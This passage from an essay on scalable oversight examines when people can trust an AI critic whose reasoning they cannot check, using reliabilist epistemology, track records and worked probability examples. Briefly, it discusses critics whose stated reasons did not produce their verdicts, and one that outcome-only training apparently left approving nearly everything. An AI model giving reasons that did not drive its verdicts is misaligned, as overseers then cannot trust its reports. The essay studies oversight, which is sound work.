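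The less likely an improvement would be if premise 3 were false, the more strongly it supports the premise. Suppose the group initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the critic detects flaws. If a critic that detects flaws would produce the improvement 90% of the time, and one that doesn't would produce it 60% of the time, seeing the improvement raises that probability only to 60%. If a critic that doesn't detect flaws would produce the improvement just 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%.

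Goldman's discussion of track records suggests where to find such results. A doctor who picks a cure from tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to have guessed, whereas a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" is easy to guess. A critic that says one particular step in a 40-step proof is wrong is more like the doctor. If changing only that step makes the proof correct, luck is a poor explanation, because a random choice would find the right step one time in 40. Planting flaws in a proof to see whether the critic's verdict changes also provides good evidence, and no one has to repair the proof.

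High accuracy is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a program that supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. The program matched facial traits between the training and test photographs, and its designers had not given it a concept of criminality. Durán argues that such accuracy is the wrong basis for calling the program reliable.

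### Whether the new cases resemble the old ones

Durán also describes the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused a guidance module that had earned a good record on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 flew differently, and its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest value the software could store for it.

A critic's record can mislead a team in the same way. The group's rise from 100 to 140 correct proofs might combine a gain in algebra, from 50 to 95 out of 100, with a drop in geometry, from 50 to 45 out of 100. If the next proof is in algebraic geometry, it's unclear which record applies. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises this problem for doctors and diagnostic systems. Which of them is more reliable can depend on how broadly someone describes the task, so the rule "trust the more reliable one" doesn't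 always give an answer.

The critic itself can also change. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) quotes Goldman's example of a reliable espresso machine. If it makes a good cup today and remains available, it will probably make one tomorrow. But AI companies often replace their models, and a new version is in effect a different machine.

The best evidence for premise 4 is a test on cases drawn at random from the work the critic will do, repeated whenever the critic, the actor or the type of work changes. Small changes to the cases are worth testing too. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that even a reliable model can fail to provide knowledge, and that this is why robustness matters. But all these tests need somebody to mark the sampled cases, and nobody can follow the new proofs.

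### Three meanings of "its reasoning cannot be checked"

People use this phrase for three different problems, which call for different remedies.

| Problem | Premises it makes harder to support | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| **The reasoning is too long.** Each step is easy, but there are too many. | 1, if the outputs are also too long to grade; 3, because nobody can go through every claim | A program that checks every step, or a random sample of steps |
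| **The reasoning is too hard.** People cannot judge even a single step. | 1 and 3, because nobody can recognise a better output or confirm a flaw; 4, because the cases people can mark are easier than the new ones | Outcomes that people can observe later, or claims broken down into simpler ones |
| **The stated reasons did not produce the verdict.** | 3, because something other than the flaw may have caused the verdict; 4, because that cause may be missing from new cases | Changing the work and seeing whether the verdict changes |

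Premise 2 is the least affected because controls compare outcomes. People who can grade the revised work don't need to understand the critiques.

Durán and Formanek define a process as opaque to people who cannot access and survey all the steps that justify its result. Under this definition, a process is opaque mainly because it is too long. Someone who knows how a processor works could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but would run out of time on a program of ordinary size.

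Even a very long argument can be checked if a machine can check each step. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take 197 days. The day after its release, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

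The check relies on the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean that verifies each step. Anyone who doubts one run can repeat it independently, and Comparator, a tool for doing so, launched in June 2026, according to Lean's news page. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is short enough to read. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had already written one for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

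The other two problems also don't affect whether a formal proof is correct. The kernel can check a step that no human would have thought of, whatever the AI's reason for writing it, so nobody has to trust the AI or a critic. Most work that people want critics for, such as essays, medical advice and ordinary written proofs, is not formal proof. A group could ask an AI to translate a written proof into Lean, but would then have to check that the translation proves the same theorem.

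### How people trust experts they cannot check

People constantly rely on sources they cannot check. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of someone who believes in relativity without knowing enough mathematics to read the books that support it. Hardwig considers this belief rational because a person can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

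Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. No single author had the skills or the time to do the whole experiment.

This defence of trust applies only partly to AI critics. Hardwig says that a layperson needs good reasons to think the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, and that the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. If a critic's stated reasons did not produce its verdict, it may never have carried out the inquiry it describes. Hardwig also allows laypeople to reject an expert who has a stake in the answer or is acting in bad faith. Bias matters less among fellow experts, because they can test the arguments. A group that cannot follow the proofs cannot test them, so it has more reason to find out what the critic's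 training rewarded.

Hardwig holds that a reason to trust an expert is not evidence for what the expert says. If so, a critic's record can justify believing that step 12 is wrong without adding to the mathematical case against it. Almassi rejects this distinction in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. Under either view, the group could rationally act on the objection, but under Hardwig's, a published correction would still need to include a mathematical reason.

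Goldman is more specific about how a novice can choose between experts. The novice can consider the experts' arguments, interests and track records, how many other experts agree with them, and what other experts think of their competence. To show why interests matter, Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A developer testing its own critic also has an interest in the result, so its tests deserve similar caution.

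Agreement adds evidence only if the sources are at least partly independent. Suppose a critic approves 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones. Its approval triples the odds that a proof is correct, and approval from an equally good critic with independent errors triples them again. Approval from a copy of the first critic adds nothing. Goldman shows that approval from a critic that only sometimes follows the first also adds nothing if that critic is as likely to follow a mistaken approval as a correct one.

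Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can have, though jurors, for instance, rarely get to look them up. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* recommends giving up on the problem as Goldman framed it.

### Computational reliabilism and its critics

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that most people already take this attitude to machine learning without saying so. Durán and Formanek developed a version for computer simulations, which they call computational reliabilism. A researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's result without following its steps, provided the simulation is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability, which also suit AI critics:

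- **Verification and validation:** the program does what its designers intended, and its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** models built in very different ways give the same result.
- **A history of successes and failures.**
- **Expert knowledge,** which they consider weak on its own.

Downstream results belong mainly to the history, which is one of the four sources. A later paper, *Beyond transparency* (2025), adds that reliability is a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, including ones that have not come up yet. The track record is evidence of that tendency.

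Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for trusting the tests themselves. A simulation that needs random numbers can't be trusted if its random-number generator is faulty. They admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends. A team that uses one AI judge to validate another faces the same problem, and has to keep justifying each check until it reaches something like an answer key or a proof checker.

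The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that counting successes leaves out how bad the failures are. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record but places an innocent person at the scene of a crime. Humphreys thinks one such error can be enough to withdraw trust, even though it barely changes the error rate. In reply, Durán separates random errors from systematic ones. If the program makes the same serious error when someone runs it again under similar conditions, the error is probably systematic and the program needs fixing. An AI critic is easy to rerun in this way, but somebody has to notice the error first.

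Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that outside evidence is enough to judge whether a tool is reliable, and argues that this also requires some knowledge of its internal features. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, agree that some basic information about how a system works is necessary, because it shows where errors are likely. Their main amendment is that reliability belongs to the person and the system together. For example, a rescue robot's screen may display "door, 100%". Its developer, who knows the system's limits, treats the label with caution and forms a reliable belief, while a new user may take it as certain and form an unreliable one.

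An actor model takes the place of that user when it reads a critique. If the actor revises its answers to satisfy every objection, a critic that is usually right can still make good answers worse.

### A dilemma for judging by results

Validation by consequences seems to be available only where it is least useful. It requires people to measure the outcome of using the judge, and if they can do that, they can often use the same measurement to check the outputs directly, so they have less need for the judge.

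One reply is that many outcomes take a lot of work to measure but can still be measured. Suppose an expert needs three days to check a proof and the group has 10,000 proofs. The experts could check a random 100 and use the judge for the other 9,900. Choosing at random also supports premise 4, since the checked proofs come from the same pool as the rest. This is a good reply to the dilemma, but it gives little reason to validate the judge by consequences, because experts who have marked 100 proofs can estimate the judge's accuracy directly by comparing its verdicts with their own, without inferring it from improvements.

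Results are harder to replace when the outcome comes late. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. Only an expert can assess the prediction now, but anyone will be able to on the day. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about air conditioning can see that a system started working after the repair an engineer recommended. A critic of experimental plans could build a similar record if laboratories ran the experiments and reported which ones failed for the reasons it gave.

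The critic may have changed by the time outcomes arrive. If an experiment takes two years and the developer replaces the model every six months, the record will be for a critic four versions old. The group can keep using the old version, or run the new one on the original plans and compare its objections with what happened. The second option works only if the new model did not learn the outcomes in training.

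Another reply is that trust can carry over from tasks people can measure to tasks they cannot. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give this mixed support. In tests by Malik and colleagues, reward models' accuracy on one benchmark was a good guide to how well they selected answers on other tasks. But in the study by Liu and colleagues, critics' comments improved German-to-Chinese translations and worsened English-to-Spanish ones. An outcome-only training method also made a critic more accurate on MATH but seems to have left it approving nearly everything on TheoremQA.

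Transfer therefore happens, but success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another that looks similar. All these experiments tested transfer to tasks that researchers could measure, but nobody can observe whether trust carries over to a task whose outcome will never be known.

The closest substitute is to test the critic on increasingly difficult proofs that experts can still check. Suppose it finds 95% of the flaws in undergraduate proofs, 90% in graduate ones and 70% in recent research. The group should then expect it to do even worse on proofs that are too hard for the experts to check. If it finds 95% at every level, the case for trust is much stronger, although harder proofs could still contain a new kind of flaw.

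### Checking one claim at a time

Someone who cannot follow a whole proof may still be able to check a single objection to it. Suppose an actor claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and supports the claim with ten pages of argument. A critic replies that when n is 40, the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The critic may have had to search for that case, but anyone can confirm it with a little arithmetic and know that the proof is wrong without reading the ten pages. In Goldman's terms, the critic has turned a question for experts into one that a novice can answer.

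OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early attempt to put this into practice. It was trained to point out bugs in code to human reviewers, who could look at the lines it named. It found many real bugs but also invented some. People working with it reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone, which suggests that checking its claims was worthwhile.

More recent systems also use models to check the claims. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier decides whether the flaws reported in a proof exist, which the team found easier than finding the flaws. But this depends on a trained checker. When Wang, Wang and colleagues asked general-purpose models to judge critiques of chatbot answers, the best agreed with human labels 73% of the time. Stronger models still need such checks, since GPT-5.5 gave wrong or incomplete reasons for about a quarter of its correct rejections in *AdvancedMathBench*.

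If a critique makes too many claims to check them all, checking a random sample gives a rough idea of its quality. For example, if 4 of its 20 claims are false, someone who checks five at random has a 28% chance of seeing only true ones. By checking samples from many critiques, a reader would soon find out that a critic is wrong a fifth of the time, but not which of the unchecked claims are false.

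Directly checking a critic's claims supports premise 3 because it shows whether the flaws the critic reports are real, but it can't show what the critic missed. "Step 12 divides by zero" is a claim about one step, but confirming "there are no other errors" may take as much work as checking the entire proof.

### Help with revisions and approval of finished work

"Trust" can mean letting a critic suggest revisions or letting it approve work that nobody else will check. Good results support the first much better than the second.

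Suppose an actor writes 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are wrong. The critic objects to 120 of the wrong ones and to none of the right ones, and the actor repairs 90. The number of correct proofs rises from 800 to 890, so the critic is useful for revision. But it approved 880 of the original proofs, and 80 of those are wrong. If a journal published every proof the critic approved, one in eleven would be wrong. The improvement comes entirely from proofs the critic rejected, so we can't use it to judge the proofs the critic approved.

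A team that only wants better revisions does not need premise 3. It needs to know that the critiques help and will keep helping, and it can discard a bad revision if something else, such as a set of tests, checks the result. Approving work safely requires more than premise 3, because the critic must also find nearly all the serious flaws, and it may miss some even if every flaw it reports is real.

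A record of approvals can look excellent even if the critic detects nothing. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, imagines a factory in which exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. An inspector called Smith plays video games and stamps every widget "OK". Jones tests each widget carefully with a detector and makes a mistake 0.3% of the time. Smith is right more often. These are the expected results for a million widgets if Jones's mistakes are equally common for good and defective ones:

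| | Smith | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct verdicts** | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| **Defective widgets approved** | 1,000 | 3 |
| **Good widgets rejected** | 0 | about 3,000 |

Adler uses the example against reliabilism. Jones can know that a widget is sound, but Smith cannot, because Smith would have approved it anyway. A further problem for AI critics is that the record of a critic like Smith improves whenever the actor does. If the actor makes half as many mistakes, half as many approved outputs will be wrong, though the critic still detects no mistakes.

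Rare errors are also hard to rule out by sampling. If experts check 100 approved proofs and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, they would have to check about 3,000 proofs and find no mistakes.

The acceptable error rate depends on what the approval is for. Schmidt and Blatt argue that a process needs a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when mistakes would do more harm. They want independent certifiers to assess systems for users who lack the expertise, and to consider how people use a system as well as how it performs. A critic certified as an aid to revision would need a new assessment before anyone let it approve work on its own.

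Tools can drift from one role to the other without such an assessment. Durán describes this happening with face recognition in criminal cases. When investigators also had DNA evidence, they were likely to discover a false match. As they began to rely on the software in cases without DNA, it became a source of evidence in its own right, and its rare errors became much more dangerous. The same could happen with an AI critic if people gradually stopped reading the work after it.
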